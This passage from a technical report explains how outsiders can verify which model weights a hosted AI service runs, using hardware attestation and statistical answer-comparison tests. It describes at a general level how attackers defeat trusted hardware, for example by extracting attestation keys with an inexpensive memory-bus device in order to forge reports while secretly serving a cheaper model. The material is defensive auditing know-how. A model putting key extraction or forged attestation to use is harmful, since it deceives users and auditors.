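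In September 2026, the specification was an open developer preview that had not reached version 1.0. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration, however, runs in one ordinary Python program with synthetic hardware evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite's 91 checks also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks for GPUs.

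Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes one run of the demonstration in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The program released the key for an approved software measurement and refused it for a changed one. The run confirms that the policy logic works, but not that real hardware would protect the weights. Siddique also warns that approving software does not remove any function it has for exporting the weights.

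### Attacks on trusted hardware

Attackers can get around a TEE's protection by exploiting bugs in its low-level software. They can also use side channels, such as the timing of a computation or its pattern of memory use, to infer secrets without reading the encrypted memory. Those with physical access can attach equipment to the server. Duddu and He leave hardware side channels out of their threat model, though their system pads answers to a fixed length so that timing doesn't reveal their original length.

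For someone checking a disclosure, an attack that extracts the hardware's signing key is more dangerous than one that leaks the weights, which mainly hurts the developer. Whoever has that key can run any model and sign a report containing any digest. As Pogorelec notes, it is impossible to tell from a signature whether the key that made it is still inside the hardware.

Such attacks have become fairly cheap. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes a device, built for under $1,000, that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract attestation keys from Intel machines. A developer that runs its own data center has the physical access this requires.

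Running the service in another company's data center helps, provided that the two companies don't collude. Apple plans to require evidence from two vendors' hardware for its most sensitive components, so an attacker would have to defeat both. Apple also photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution before sealing the servers, and an outside observer monitors later checks. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the dependence on hardware, but they still require many times as much computation as the work they verify.

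### Comparing answers with reference weights

A tester who has a model's weights can check a hosted service without the provider's cooperation by running the model and comparing its answers with the service's. This is mainly useful for open models hosted by other companies, because anyone can run their own copy. For a closed model, only someone with a trusted copy can do this. Other people can compare the service's current answers with earlier ones, which may reveal a change but can't show whether the original model was the one described in the model card.

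Models choose words partly at random, so the tester has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. Let $x$ and $x'$ be independent answers from the reference model, $y$ and $y'$ independent answers from the service, and $k$ a function that scores how similar two answers are. Then, with $E$ for the average,

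$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x, x')] + E[k(y, y')] - 2E[k(x, y)]$$

If the service runs the reference model, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, so the result is zero.

Take a question with only two possible answers, and let $k$ be 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The reference model answers "yes" 60% of the time and the service 50%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.52, two answers from the service with probability 0.50, and one from each also with probability 0.50. This gives

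$$0.52 + 0.50 - 2 \times 0.50 = 0.02$$

To check whether a difference of 0.02 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups differ by at least that much.

Gao and colleagues tried this on deliberately altered models. Using a similarity score that compares text character by character and an average of 10 answers per prompt, they had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an alteration. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints (hosted copies) of four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would produce one or two such results. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be quantization, fine-tuning, a watermark or a faulty setting.

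### How many queries a test needs

Small changes require many more queries. Suppose a change lowers the share of "yes" answers from 60% to 55%. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{0.05^2} \approx 2{,}050$$

answers from each source. If the provider sends only a tenth of its traffic to the altered model, the difference shrinks to half a percentage point and the number rises to about 200,000. Longer answers contain more evidence, so practical tests can use far fewer. Repeated testing causes a different problem, because a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about 18 false alarms a year.

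Later methods get more information from each query:

- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks the service's answer to a prompt among answers from the reference model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The prompts can look like ordinary traffic, which makes it harder for a provider to recognize the test and send it to the genuine model.
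- *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests one token at a time and tracks the probabilities that the service reports for it. This detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only if the provider reports probabilities, and it detects changes over time without identifying the original model.
- *DiFR* (2025) has the tester repeat the computation with the same random seed as the provider and measure how far the tokens diverge. Within 300 output tokens, it separated 4-bit copies from honest runs almost perfectly, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The tester needs the weights and the provider's seed.

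*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests using only the text of answers struggle to detect subtle changes and providers that randomly substitute another model. A model's behavior is also weak evidence of which model it is. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's model answered ethical questions differently from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and concluded that it was Apple's own. The differences make it unlikely that Apple was serving one of those models unchanged, but fine-tuning one of them or giving it a system prompt could also produce such differences.

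### What a secret change would look like

Suppose the developer replaces the example model with a cheaper one and doesn't tell anyone. What outsiders could notice depends on the method:

| Method | Whom users trust | Main cost | What outsiders notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published digest with later audits | The auditor, and the developer between audits | Access to servers and minutes of hashing | Nothing until an audit finds a different digest |
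| TEE with logged software and weights | Chip makers and whoever inspects the software | Usually a few percent of speed | Clients refuse to connect, or a new digest appears in the log |
| TEE with only software logged | The same parties, and the developer for the weights | About the same | Possibly nothing |
| Answers signed with the provider's key | The provider | Very little | Nothing at first, but saved answers may later be evidence |
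| Statistical test | The tester and the source of the reference weights | From a few hundred tokens to many thousands of answers | A difference in the answers, if it is large enough |

A statistical test can also catch a forged hardware report. A developer with a key extracted from the hardware can sign a report containing the digest 7d41...b8c6 while running the cheaper model, and every client will accept it. But the answers come from the cheaper model, so an auditor with the committed weights can compare them with the answers those weights produce.
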